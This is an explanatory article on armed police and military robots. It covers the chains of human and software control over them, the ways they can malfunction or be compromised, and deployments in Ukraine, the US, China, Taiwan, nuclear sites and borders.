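# Armed police robots and robot infantry: what happens if the machines guarding infrastructure are taken over

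## What armed robots are and how people control them

An armed robot is a machine that carries a weapon and is controlled by a person at a distance, by onboard software, or by both. Armies, police forces and the owners of private sites are buying robots to do work that soldiers, officers and guards used to do, and some of these robots are armed or could be.

Much of the recent evidence on how armed ground robots are used comes from the war in Ukraine. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) traces them to tracked flatbeds that carried supplies to cut-off positions and brought out the wounded. Better communications then made it practical to mount guns on these vehicles. North of Dobropillya, in Donetsk Oblast, operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with large-calibre machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad; no Ukrainian infantry took part.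 *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) reports that another robot, a Droid TW 12.7, held a position under remote control for 45 days.

Ground robots in the war in Ukraine are mostly used for transport, and armed missions are probably still the minority. TechRadar's *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work* reports that Ukraine's military logged 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 19,940 in July. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* gives 31,398 missions for October, all for logistics and evacuation.

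### The control chain

An armed robot might be a tracked vehicle about the size of a quad bike, with cameras and a machine gun on a powered mount. An order passes through several parts before the robot moves or fires, and at each part somebody can give an instruction, or at least supply an input that changes what the robot does.

The operator sits at a console that shows the robot's video and has controls for driving and for the weapon. The console can be some distance from the robot. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* describes a soldier who directs supply and evacuation robots from a basement less than 10 km from the front. The operator's commander gives orders through the operator, and a relief operator takes over at the end of a shift. An administrator manages the accounts and keys, and can let any of these people in or lock them out. Anyone else who gets hold of a logged-in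 console has the operator's powers, because the robot responds to the console regardless of who is using it.

The command link is the radio, cable or network connection that carries orders to the robot and sends video and data back. A company that runs the network can block those orders, though it does not normally write them. In February 2026 Starlink, the satellite internet service, blocked Russian military use of its terminals, and Noone reports that Ukraine has had an advantage in this area since. Anyone with a strong enough transmitter can also jam a radio link by drowning out its signal, and an outsider may be able to insert commands if the link is badly protected.

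The robot's onboard computer turns commands such as "forward" or "aim left" into currents that drive the motors. It also stores any mission the crew loaded before departure. The crew can give it instructions, as can a technician who plugs in a maintenance cable, and its software already contains standing instructions from the programmers who wrote it. Anyone who controls this computer has nearly full control of the robot, whatever the console shows.

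The computer receives data from cameras, often a satellite-navigation receiver, and perhaps a thermal imager and a laser scanner. Although these sensors aren't meant for giving orders, a person who paints a sign, parks a decoy or transmits false satellite-navigation signals (known as spoofing) supplies data that the robot will act on.

Navigation software uses that data to work out where the robot is and where to go next. Before one Ukrainian mission, soldiers of the "Lava" regiment scanned a route with a laser and built a three-dimensional model of it. UNIAN, relying on the regiment's own claim and video, reports that the robot then drove nearly 20 km along the route with no operator steering. The soldiers had directed the robot in advance by making the model. Navigation can also depend on outside signals. Ryan's *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* describes a Ukrainian corps that set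 up radio beacons on the ground to keep its aerial drones flying through heavy GPS jamming. Whoever runs a beacon or navigation satellite partly controls where the machines that use it go.

Target recognition software compares what the sensors pick up with a target profile, a stored description of what counts as a target. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an operator might specify a certain kind of enemy vehicle, and the system then searches its area for examples. If the software is a trained model, what it identifies as a vehicle also depends on the images people chose to train it on. Many remotely controlled robots have no target recognition, or use it only to draw a box around possible targets on the operator's screen.

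Weapon release is the last step, the electrical signal that fires the gun. It can come from the operator's trigger or the onboard computer, depending on the design. The crew that loads the weapon and sets its safety catch also controls whether it can fire, but only until the robot leaves.

The maker's update server is outside this sequence but can affect nearly every part of it. Robots download new software from the server, and an update can change how a robot steers, what it recognises and which consoles it accepts. The maker's engineers can send an update, and so can anyone who holds the digital key that marks updates as genuine. Suppliers may also contribute code to an update without dealing with the robot's owner. Some robots will instead load updates from a laptop, so whoever is using the laptop can make the same changes.

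### How much the person decides

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot and fires its weapon from a distance. Software may steady the picture or hold the gun level, but the weapon fires only when the person pulls the trigger. This is true however many robots are used. Ryan describes an assault near Lyptsi in December 2024 that used dozens of ground robots and small aerial drones, and the vehicles still needed human operators.

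In a second arrangement, software searches for and tracks targets, but a person must approve each shot. The closest-sounding legal term, "semi-autonomous", is looser. A US Senate bill on the government's GovInfo site defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has already selected. Under that definition, one selection could cover several shots, and the operator could make it before the robot leaves the garage.

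Under supervision with a veto, the software chooses targets and fires while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, the gun fires, whereas a robot that needs approval would not. The two arrangements may look almost identical on a console. The value of the veto depends on how long the supervisor has to use it and whether the link is working at that moment. A supervisor with two seconds to act and six robots to watch can seldom use it.

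The last arrangement is autonomy after activation, and states have tried to agree on a definition of weapons that work this way. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts text on them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated" set of parts that includes at least one weapon. To qualify, the system must be able to carry out three tasks with no human operator intervening: identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it. A system still counts if a human set the parameters of its targets, or if it can be used to injure people or damage objects without killing anyone. On a plain reading, a robot whose supervisor can veto its actions also counts, since it can do all three tasks without the supervisor intervening.

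The clarification about parameters addresses the objection that a person always chooses the target in some sense. Sari separates two cases. An operator may pick out a specific target and send a weapon to hit it. Or the operator may name a category and leave the weapon to find members of it, in which case the human and the machine each do part of the selecting. He argues that definitions should look at this division of labour instead of treating selection as something the machine does alone. That seems right. A practical consequence is that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out.

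A robot's appearance doesn't determine how people control it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun mounted on ships that the US Navy brought into service in 1980, searches for incoming threats, tracks them, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement. The robots at Dobropillya did the work of infantry, and people controlled them throughout. A humanoid soldier that somebody steers with a headset and gloves would also be teleoperated. A robot can also be autonomous in one function but not in another. The "Lava" robot drove itself, but nothing in the accounts of its mission suggests that it chose anything to shoot at.

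The December wording was provisional, and the report that the GGE adopted in September 2026 changed it. According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, "functionally integrated" was replaced by components "operating together". The older phrase covered components that the weapon needs in order to operate. It would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The newer phrase suits a network in which one sensor spots a target, a separate computer checks it and the nearest weapon fires, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next. In such a network, nobody can say in advance exactly which machines make up the weapon system. At a guarded site, a fence camera that sends images to an armed robot might count as part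 of the weapon system.

The group's chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that a campaign group, Stop Killer Robots, complained of a watered-down definition. For networked systems, the most persuasive reading seems to be the one in EJIL: Talk!, that the characterisation became broader and less certain. However, the new text also refers to engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life, which could narrow it. Both versions keep the core of the definition, that the system can identify, select and engage a target without a human intervening.

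### Malfunction, bad orders and compromise

When a robot causes serious harm, it may have malfunctioned, followed a foolish order or been taken over by an intruder, and a bystander may not be able to tell which.

A malfunction is a failure that no attacker caused. For example, mud on a lens could make the recognition software label a tractor as an armoured car, so that the robot fires on it. Fixing the fault is an engineering problem. Until it is fixed, the operator's stop command has a fair chance of working, because only one part has failed and the owner still controls the rest of the system.

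A robot and its control system can work correctly and still leave a site unprotected if a commander gives a lawful but bad order. For example, a commander with full authority might send the robot away from the gate it is guarding to investigate a noise, allowing thieves to walk in. Software patches and passwords would not prevent this.

A system is compromised when someone without authority can direct, alter or disable it. For example, an intruder with a stolen operator password could turn a robot's gun away from the gate it guards. The robot is compromised as soon as the intruder is able to move the gun, so it may behave normally for months afterward. The owner also has less reason to trust the stop command, which may travel through parts the intruder controls. An employee who goes beyond what the job permits also counts as an intruder, as does someone who jams the robot's signal and leaves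 it stranded, even without being able to steer it.

A compromise can be hard to tell from a malfunction. If someone tampered with the recognition software a year ago, the shot at the tractor resulted from a compromise, but everyone will take it for a malfunction, at least until somebody examines the software.

### Why jamming pushes designers towards autonomy

A robot needs a working communications link if someone operates it remotely or has to approve each shot from somewhere else. An enemy who cannot break into the robot can therefore still defeat it by jamming that link. Conventional radio links are easy to jam. Starlink has held up for much longer, partly because it switches rapidly between frequencies, but Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that it is "not impervious". Russia already has truck-sized jammers, but they are expensive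 and Ukrainian drone crews keep destroying them. Russia is also working with China on other ways to block Starlink.

One solution is a robot that can work without the link. Tollast expects the Ukrainians to work hard on full autonomy and probably achieve it at scale, although even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross the churned-up ground between the lines. The "Lava" mission was a step toward this, since a robot that follows a stored route can keep going during a Starlink outage. According to UNIAN, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says the goal is battlefield effectiveness, not 100 percent autonomy.

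If a robot has no receiver for commands, nobody can hijack it by sending them, but its owner cannot send any either. Suppose a commander sends out a robot to fire on any truck that uses a certain road before dawn, and a ceasefire takes effect at 2 a.m. If the robot has a link, the commander can end the mission with one message. Otherwise, the commander must either rely on a timer, if the designers included one (self-deactivation is among the measures in the GGE's December text), or send somebody out to a machine that may shoot at them.

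A robot with no link to its operators can still be attacked through its sensors, its stored map, its target profile or the last software it received. Someone who alters the target profile in the depot may even have an easier time, because nobody can watch the robot or call it back afterwards.

Designers can compromise by letting the robot drive itself but requiring a live link before it fires. If the link is jammed, the robot can still reach its position but can't shoot. An army in the middle of an assault would consider that a failure, so the pressure towards autonomous firing is strongest at the front. The owner of a power station might well accept it, because a guard robot there works at short range, on ground where the owner can place radio relays every few hundred metres and send a person to the gate if the video feed is lost.

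## Proposals for police robots and robot infantry

Most robots that police forces and armies have bought so far are unarmed. Ukraine's mainly carry cargo, and the four robot dogs that US immigration officers have ordered will carry cameras and gas detectors. But a few armed robots are already in use, and military institutions in China and Taiwan are working on others for riots and urban combat.

### Police robots in the United States

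In July 2016 a gunman, Micah Xavier Johnson, shot and killed five Dallas police officers, then held out inside a college building. After negotiations failed, officers put about a pound of explosive on the arm of an ANDROS, a remotely driven bomb-disposal robot made by Remotec, a subsidiary of Northrop Grumman. They drove it up to him and detonated the charge. It was the first time US police had killed someone with a robot. People made every decision, including the decision to kill.

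The department had armed an unarmed robot within hours, using explosive it already had. Any robot with an arm or a flat back could be converted in much the same way, so machines bought as "unarmed" might still carry weapons in an emergency.

San Francisco tried to write rules for such an emergency in advance. On 29 November 2022 its Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with a robot if lives were in imminent danger and no other force would work. Only a few senior officers could have authorised it. The police had no armed robots and said they had no plans to fit guns to them, though they could attach explosives. After protests the board reversed itself a week later, so the permission never took effect.

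The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, credits San Francisco as the first city to ban police from using deadly force through robots, but thinks the ban is too narrow. In a warning issued around the start of July 2026, it called for rules that cover drones as well as ground robots and that also prohibit pepper spray, rubber bullets, tasers and deliberate collisions. EFF had earlier opposed arming any police robot, whether a person or software controls it, partly because police tend to find new uses for equipment they already own (mission creep).

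A podcast interview with Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, helped prompt the new warning. Skydio supplies drones to many US police forces. The interviewer asked about a public belief that Skydio would stop the military from arming its drones. Bry said the company had been wrong to give people that impression. He called it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban a use because it seems bad to them. EFF concludes that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do. That goes further than Bry did, because the question was about the military and the remarks EFF quotes don't mention police. But his reasoning would apply equally to police, and Skydio sells them whole fleets of drones.

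EFF also complains that whether US police arm their drones depends more on company ethics than on legislation. This is slightly overstated, because a 2018 federal law already prohibits drones armed with dangerous weapons. DroneLife mentions the law in its account of a bill on police drones for use against active shooters, which would allow strobe lights, speakers and sound emitters, but no weapons. The 2018 law applies only to aircraft, so it would not cover a ground robot like the one in Dallas.

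Drones with less harmful weapons are closer to use. The company Campus Guardian Angel planned pilot programmes in Georgia and Florida schools for autumn 2026, with remotely piloted drones that can swarm a gunman, crash into him and shoot irritants. EFF objects that the demonstrations crash drones into stationary mannequins, and that a gunman who shoots at a small drone may hit the people running away behind it. Axon, the maker of the Taser, had earlier proposed a remote-controlled drone with a taser for the same purpose. EFF opposed that proposal too, and Axon paused the project after a public backlash.

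### Robot dogs for immigration officers

On 27 August 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) posted an entry titled "Boston Dynamics SPOT Robots Procurement" in a public database of planned federal purchases. This closely watched purchase involves no weapons. Spot is a four-legged robot that can climb stairs, and an operator either steers it or sends it along a mapped route. The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026) reports that ICE expected to spend between $1 million and $2 million, without a competition, under a simplified procedure for off-the-shelf goods. The entry gave the place of performance as Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, without explaining why. Fortune (2026) reports that ICE also posted a market-research notice for "quadruped unmanned ground vehicles", with draft specifications.

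ICE has since committed $1.3 million under a contract with Radeco, a Connecticut company, for four Spots and accessories to be bought within six months, according to Scripps News' *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*. That is $325,000 for each robot with its equipment, compared with a list price of about $75,000 for a Spot. The Next Web had estimated from the budget and the list price that ICE might get low tens of robots. The accessories include radiation and toxic-gas sensors and a five-foot arm for looking on top of closets and bunk beds.

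ICE plans to send the robots into smuggling tunnels on the southwest border and other places that might be dangerous for officers. The Daily Beast's *ICE Goes Full RoboCop With $2 Million Mechanical Mutts* cites an NBC News report in which an official said the robots would not make arrests. Boston Dynamics went further, telling Scripps News that any suggestion the robots will support detentions or deportations is false. It is hard to see how the company could know that. In FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, an ICE spokesperson attributed the agency's choice of equipment to its officers' need "to safely arrest and remove criminal illegal aliens". A camera that can see on top of a bunk bed can help officers find and arrest a person hiding there, though it can also warn them of someone waiting with a gun.

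Boston Dynamics forbids its customers to arm its robots. In 2022 it also led six robotics companies in an open letter pledging not to weaponise their machines or help anyone else to do so. Patrick Eddington, a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that the ban would offer almost no protection during an actual abuse. If ICE agents used a robot dog to corral migrants, he said, the maker would have no override, and the practical checks would be the agent holding the controller, the way the government had set up the network, and lawsuits or public pressure afterwards. A maker can refuse the next order or stop servicing the robots, but neither would stop an abuse already under way.

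Public objection has stopped a purchase like this before. The New York Police Department cancelled its Spot contract in 2021 after complaints from residents.

### Machines for crowds in China

Chinese police may already have a robot that can use force on someone without a human decision. The Straits Times' *How to catch a baddie* describes a robot dog that the company Nexwise showed at a police technology expo in Jiangsu in September. If a person raises a knife in front of it, the robot fires a net over them without waiting for an operator. Nexwise has trained it to respond to more than 200 situations, including behaviour that its software classes as suspicious or hostile. The company's devices have gone to 30 cities in nine provinces. The robot dog is in use on the streets of the Ningxia and Guangxi regions and the city of Zhuhai.

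A net is a mild weapon, but this robot identifies, selects and engages a person without human intervention, which armed robots at the front in Ukraine mostly do not do. Much of the account comes from a company at a trade show, and it isn't clear how many of the robots on the streets have the launcher or whether any of them has netted anybody.

Chinese developers have worked on robots of this kind for a decade. The Washington Times (2016) reported on AnBot, a patrol robot from China's National Defense University with an "electrically charged riot control tool". A traffic robot on trial in Hangzhou, however, has no gun and no power to arrest, according to The Citizen's *China deploys robots to help police control traffic*. It waves its arms in time with the traffic lights and politely warns e-bike riders who aren't wearing helmets.

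Du Bo and fellow engineers at a university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary internal security force, have proposed using unmanned machines to put down mass unrest. Their study appeared in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*, and most of what is known about it abroad comes from the South China Morning Post. Il Giornale's *Zero contatto fisico*, which draws on that coverage, describes the scenario. Rumours of a military coup bring a crowd into the central square of a large city, and the crowd sets out to storm government buildings. No soldiers or police officers go to the square. Reconnaissance drones scan the crowd and pick out the instigators, while unmanned armoured vehicles form a moving barrier. Other machines broadcast messages and cut off communications so that nobody can spread the protest online. Drones, vehicles and robot dogs with nets and tasers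 then seize the people the system has identified, and the rest of the crowd goes home.

Accounts differ on who decides to fire. According to Il Giornale, software runs all four stages, while human supervisors stay off site and set ethical limits but give no tactical orders. TechRadar's *Robots are fighting wars and helping to quash riots* describes arrest as a decision that a person still makes remotely. Supervisors have at most a veto in the first account but must approve each seizure in the second, which matters if the software mistakes a bystander for a ringleader. Both accounts describe a study, and there is no sign that anyone has built the whole system.

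The scenario is set in "New City", which appears to be Taipei after China has taken control of Taiwan. In the scenario, outside powers stir up violence to delay unification. The study is therefore partly about occupation, where a government may worry more than usual about sending its own troops against a crowd.

Norinco, a state-owned Chinese arms company, is also developing a humanoid robot for crowd control. It showed the robot, called Fuxi, with a baton and a shield at a Beijing robotics conference in August 2026. Finance.ua's *Гуманоидные роботы для противодействия массовым беспорядкам*, relaying the Japanese agency Kyodo, reports that developers trained Fuxi on the movements of armed police officers and that it can push people back with the shield. An operator can control it remotely with his own movements, which it copies in real time. Nothing shown in public suggests that Fuxi decides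 for itself when to use force, and Norinco is still testing it.

The People's Armed Police also trains with attack drones. *Chinese People's Armed Police train with FPV drones* (2025), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, shows a unit in Yunnan flying one through a window at a simulated target. Because the force does both police and military work, its police robots are hard to separate from its military ones.

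### Ukraine's 25,000 ground robots

In April 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that the ministry would contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, about twice as many as in all of 2025. Military Times (2026) reports that he wants robots to do all frontline logistics. The ministry's procurement agency had already signed 19 contracts worth 11 billion hryvnias, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry to contract 25,000 ground robotic systems in H1 2026*.

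The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's later statement, *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026), puts the total at a little over 22,000. It includes mission figures for June, so the ministry probably missed its mid-year target by a modest margin, although it was still signing contracts. By then the ministry had delivered "thousands" of the robots to units, including 2,069 that combat units had chosen themselves through a state marketplace.

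The vast majority of the contracted robots carry supplies, so headlines about 25,000 robots manning the front line are misleading. Engineering robots are the second-largest group and combat robots the smallest. The ministry doesn't say how many of them are armed. In June, units carried out more than 16,600 logistics and evacuation missions with ground robots, delivering ammunition and food and bringing back the wounded and the dead. Some combat robots carry machine guns or rocket launchers, and in the best-documented cases, such as the attack near Dobropillya, people aimed and fired the weapons remotely.

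The ministry gives units points for robot missions, including food deliveries. Units can exchange the points for attack drones, heavy bomber drones, electronic warfare equipment or more ground robots. This gives commanders a reason to send a robot even when a soldier could do the job, as the ministry intends, but it also means that mission counts partly reflect the incentive.

Ukraine is buying ground robots because it is short of soldiers and the ground near the front is deadly. Meta-Defense's *Ukraine launches procurement of 25,000 UGV ground robots by mid-2026* (2026) describes the plan as a way to give the most exposed tasks to machines while pressure on troop numbers stays high. It also identifies jamming as a recurring technical constraint, which buying more robots won't remove.

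### Humanoids and armed robot dogs

Two-legged robot soldiers are much further from use. In September 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents. The full article, which The Indian Express reprinted as *From dance floor to war*, reports no evidence that China has deployed an armed humanoid with an operational military unit. The robots use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

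Reuters did find a good deal of planning. In an August 2025 paper, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology modelled an assault on an enemy-held building. Six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, join two assault teams and clear the building room by room alongside human troops. The researchers assumed equipment that they thought might exist in five to ten years. They did not specify what weapons the robots would carry, when the robots could fire or what they should do about civilians. The study therefore leaves out the hardest part of clearing a building where people may be sheltering, which is deciding whom not to shoot.

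A July 2025 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese army's newspaper, suggested that humanoid robots might move from supporting troops to primary combat. It also considered how a robot might get permission to shoot a living target that a human had verified, so a person would, at least in principle, approve the shot. In March 2026, China's defence ministry said that weapons using AI should stay under human control.

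The purchases are small. The Chinese army sought one humanoid in May 2025, with installation and training, but Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had filled the tender. In June 2026 the army budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label sensor data for humanoids. Norinco advertises Fuxi, the robot with the riot shield, for sentry duty and reconnaissance as well. The US Army launched a competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities" in 2025, with up to 10 finalists and as much as $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. It listed offensive missions in cities among the possible roles.

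It isn't clear that armies should want humanoid robots. Juo-Min Chou of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research told Reuters that hands and feet might help inside buildings, tunnels and ships, but that robots with four legs, tracks or wheels would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy for simple reconnaissance and supply. Ukraine's experience supports her view, since most of its thousands of working robots are small cargo vehicles. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doesn't consider humanoids practical on the battlefield today, but thinks they could be in five to ten years.

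Armed robot dogs are further along. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* describes an April 2026 broadcast on Chinese state television in which soldiers from the Tibet Military Region evaluated a robot dog with an acoustic weapon on its back. State media have also shown robot dogs with guns in exercises. The footage doesn't show who fires. Jacek Raubo, a Polish security researcher, told the technology site Spider's Web that such displays show off technological strength and work almost as psychological operations.

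In June 2026, Taiwan's main military research institute, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, showed three robot dogs based on a machine made by the US company Ghost Robotics. One of them is armed. FAPA's *Taiwan Unveils Robot Dogs to Strengthen Defense and Resilience* (2026), from a Taiwanese-American advocacy group, describes its weapon station as remote-controlled, while FTV News reports that AI recognises and locks onto moving enemies. The two descriptions could both be accurate if the software aims and a person fires, but neither confirms this. Possible missions include airfield security, riot control and urban warfare. The institute sees demand from the marines and the coast guard but had no formal order when it unveiled the robots, according to eWeek's *Taiwan Showcases Armed 'Robot Dogs' for South China Sea Patrols*.

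### The case for armed robots and the case against

Supporters mainly argue that a robot can go where a person might die. Fedorov, in remarks carried by the Ukrainian broadcaster UATV, said that the more tasks robots perform, the more soldiers' lives Ukraine can save. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Reuters that a robot can be expendable if losing it saves a human life. During a 2024 standoff, someone repeatedly shot a Spot robot that Massachusetts State Police were using, and those bullets might otherwise have hit an officer.

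This is a strong argument for using robots but a weaker one for arming them. A robotic vehicle that takes ammunition to a trench keeps a driver out of danger whether or not it has a gun, and a Spot robot can look around a corner without a taser. Unarmed machines already provide most of the benefit that Fedorov and ICE describe. The argument supports arming a robot only when the dangerous task is the fighting itself, such as an assault on a defended position.

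Another argument is that robots let people wait before shooting. An officer facing an armed man may shoot because he fears for his life, but an operator at a console can wait to see whether the man puts the gun down. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that robots could behave more cautiously than soldiers in war because they have no need to protect themselves. In a milder version of the claim, an ICE spokesperson told The Daily Beast that robots let officers make better-informed decisions and sometimes resolve an incident without sending anyone in.

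Operators do not always use the extra time. In Dallas, the robot kept officers out of the gunman's range, and they used it to kill him. Their chief maintained that every other option would have put officers at risk. In Ukraine, drone operators often have no interest in waiting. Paweł Wawrzyński of the Polish research institute IDEAS told Spider's Web that an attack can follow as soon as an operator recognises a target. The Nexwise robot dog fires its net by itself when it detects a knife, so officers get no time to think. The rules and the design therefore have to require restraint, even though distance makes it easier.

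Labour shortages are a more practical motive. Ukraine lacks soldiers, and The Next Web reports that robots are filling gaps left by security guards, who quit at twice the rate of other workers. Robots save less labour than they appear to as long as each one needs an operator and somebody to repair it. To save a lot of labour, an army has to let one person supervise many robots, which leaves that person less attention for each decision to shoot.

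Critics worry that force becomes easier to use when the people using it risk nothing. EFF fears that drones carrying irritants in schools will make armed drones seem normal for other police work. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a US privacy group, told Scripps News that he expects to see ICE's robots at protests more often. Neither has shown that these predictions will come true, and the reversals in San Francisco and New York suggest that public opposition can prevent such uses, at least where the public has a say.

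Kyunghyang Shinmun's *중국에서 드론·로봇개 활용한 '무인 시위진압' 시나리오 공개*, also relying on the South China Morning Post, reports that some security experts responding to the Chinese riot study think robots could help the authorities avoid bloodshed and politically damaging crackdowns. If the state was going to disperse a crowd anyway, nets and tasers would certainly be better than rifles. But the political damage from a crackdown is one reason governments hesitate to order one. If robots reduce that damage, there may be more crackdowns, each less bloody. Which effect is larger depends on the government, and there is no evidence yet either way.

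A serious objection to machines that choose their own targets is that they may choose wrongly. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported a warning from an unnamed expert in Beijing that misidentification could harm innocent civilians and that hackers could target the central AI system and its network. Even an officer standing in a dense crowd has difficulty telling a violent instigator from a frightened passer-by. The International Committee of the Red Cross has cautioned that autonomous weapons used in war may have difficulty recognising surrender, because it depends on context, conduct and intent.

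The objection has less force when a person has already chosen the target. Kaja Kowalczewska, a legal scholar at the University of Wrocław, told Spider's Web that software which tracks a target a human has recognised and approved is qualitatively different from a system that selects one. Wawrzyński explains that a tracking program only has to find in each new frame what the operator pointed at, whereas a program that selects targets must search the whole image for anything that matches a pattern. Mistakes are possible in both cases. If a civilian walks up to a vehicle that a drone is tracking, somebody still has to notice and be able to call off the attack. Soldiers and police officers make terrible mistakes too, and nobody seems to have compared their error rates with those of armed robots in similar situations.

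The last objection is that a robot cannot refuse an order. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, warned that a dictator could use autonomous weapons against his own people without fearing that the troops would turn on him. Remote control weakens this objection because a human operator can still refuse. However, clearing a city square with police officers requires the cooperation of thousands of people, and the machines in Du Bo's study could reduce that number to perhaps a few dozen.

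## Robots that guard infrastructure

The robots that patrol data centres in 2026 carry cameras and other sensors, and published accounts of them mention no weapons. Armed machines guard some nuclear sites and borders. Most are guns on fixed mounts, and in most cases a person in a control room has to fire them.

### Patrol robots at data centres

A large data centre can cover dozens of acres, more than guards and fixed cameras can watch. Some owners use Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, to watch the rest. Others use the Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics. Taiwan's military researchers adapted one of the company's robot dogs to carry a gun.

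A Spot for a data centre costs $175,000 to $300,000, depending on what the customer needs (Angelo, 2026, *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*). The Vision 60 starts at $165,000, according to Jacobs, in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*. Boston Dynamics estimates that a Spot pays for itself within two years, or 18 months in Jacobs's account. Since a human guard can cost about $150,000 a year, according to Jacobs, a $300,000 robot breaks even after two years only if it saves the whole cost of one guard and never needs repairs. But Michael Subhan, Ghost Robotics' chief growth officer, says his robots help guards rather than replace them. Much of the saving would then have to come from not hiring more guards, or from equipment breakdowns that a robot spots early.

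These robots still seem to be rare. Subhan says a "handful" of data centres use the Vision 60, out of roughly 5,000 in the United States. There is no public total for Spot, but Novva Data Centers uses a team of Spot robots at a 1.5-million-square-foot site in Utah.

The Vision 60 mostly patrols the outside of a site. Spot also works indoors, where it looks for leaks and overheating power units and listens for odd noises. Customers also want Spot for mapping sites and monitoring construction. Jacobs reports that people watch the live video and make the final decision about anything a robot records. Those people may not work for the site's owner. Asylon Robotics' *Security Automation* (2024), a sales page, offers patrols by robot dogs and drones as a managed service, with staff at a separate operations centre who check possible threats and decide whether to escalate.

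### Remote-controlled guns at nuclear sites

Y-12 in Tennessee was the first site in the US nuclear weapons complex to install remotely operated guns. Sandia National Laboratories' *Remotely controlled guns guarding Y-12 high-security sites* describes rifles on motorised mounts, which security officers aim and fire from a control room. The guns cannot fire without a human, and operating one takes two people. When Sandia simulated attacks, the guns often delayed the attackers and gave human guards a better chance of stopping them.

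The U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety Functions and Other Features of Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* (2008) is a voluntary standard for remotely operated guns, which becomes binding if a contract adopts it. Under the standard, a weapon "must not fire except upon command of a human operator". The operator has to send three separate commands, to enable, arm and fire the weapon, and no single fault may produce two of them. At least one command must close its own hard-wired circuit, which controls the power close to the trigger. If the gun loses power or communications, its safeties must go on and stay on when the connection returns.

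The department puts the chance of all three commands failing together at less than one in a million. Three unrelated faults that each occur one time in a hundred would give that figure (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). But the calculation covers only accidents, and the probabilities no longer multiply when an intruder at the operator's console can send all three commands on purpose. The hard-wired circuit could still stop someone who breaks in over a network if a person has to close it by hand. Requiring a second person to enable the gun would also help, but the standard leaves that optional.

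Private nuclear plants in the United States are further behind. In *Advanced Security Technologies*, Idaho National Laboratory plans to help deploy remotely operated weapons at one or more sites. For now, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control* describes more traditional protection, with armed officers, bullet-resisting positions and robust barriers. Sandia National Laboratories' *Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* warns that military versions of these weapons lack the safety design needed for other security work. Sandia's own control system lets one operator handle several weapons, which saves staff but loses the protection of a second person unless the site adds one.

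### Sentry guns on borders

South Korea has placed a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, in the demilitarised zone along its border with North Korea, and accounts conflict on whether a human must fire it. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that the maker, Samsung Techwin, said in 2010 that the gun cannot fire automatically. Other sources, including a report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research, describe an autonomous mode. In 2007 the leader of the Samsung team had said that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot, and Velez-Green takes this to mean that the robot could make it instead. One word is weak evidence for that, and he accepts that the question is open.

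StrategyPage (2020) reports that another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, can be set to run automatically, without human control, and that the maker can change most of its safety features at a customer's request. It is unclear whether the gun has ever shot anyone in automatic mode. An intruder with enough access might be able to change the same settings.

Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the demilitarised zone as an enemy. Velez-Green defends this rule, arguing that civilians don't go there. The same rule would be disastrous at a data centre, where electricians, cleaners and delivery drivers come and go. Demonstrators may come too. Common Dreams reports crowds of dozens and even hundreds at the sites of proposed data centres in several US states.

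Humans appear to fire the guns on Israel's fence with Gaza. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes Sentry-Tech, a system of machine guns on towers that observers activate from a command centre. Soldiers there fire at the push of a button, according to Greenberg's *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza*. However, TRT World cites the journalist Barbara Opall-Rome, who reported that the developers designed the system to work without human input, and that a commander would have to approve each shot until the army trusted its sensors and operators. Rafael, the manufacturer, maintains that a human makes the final decision. Harris (2016) later visited the fence and reported that soldiers in an observation room controlled both the camera and the gun.

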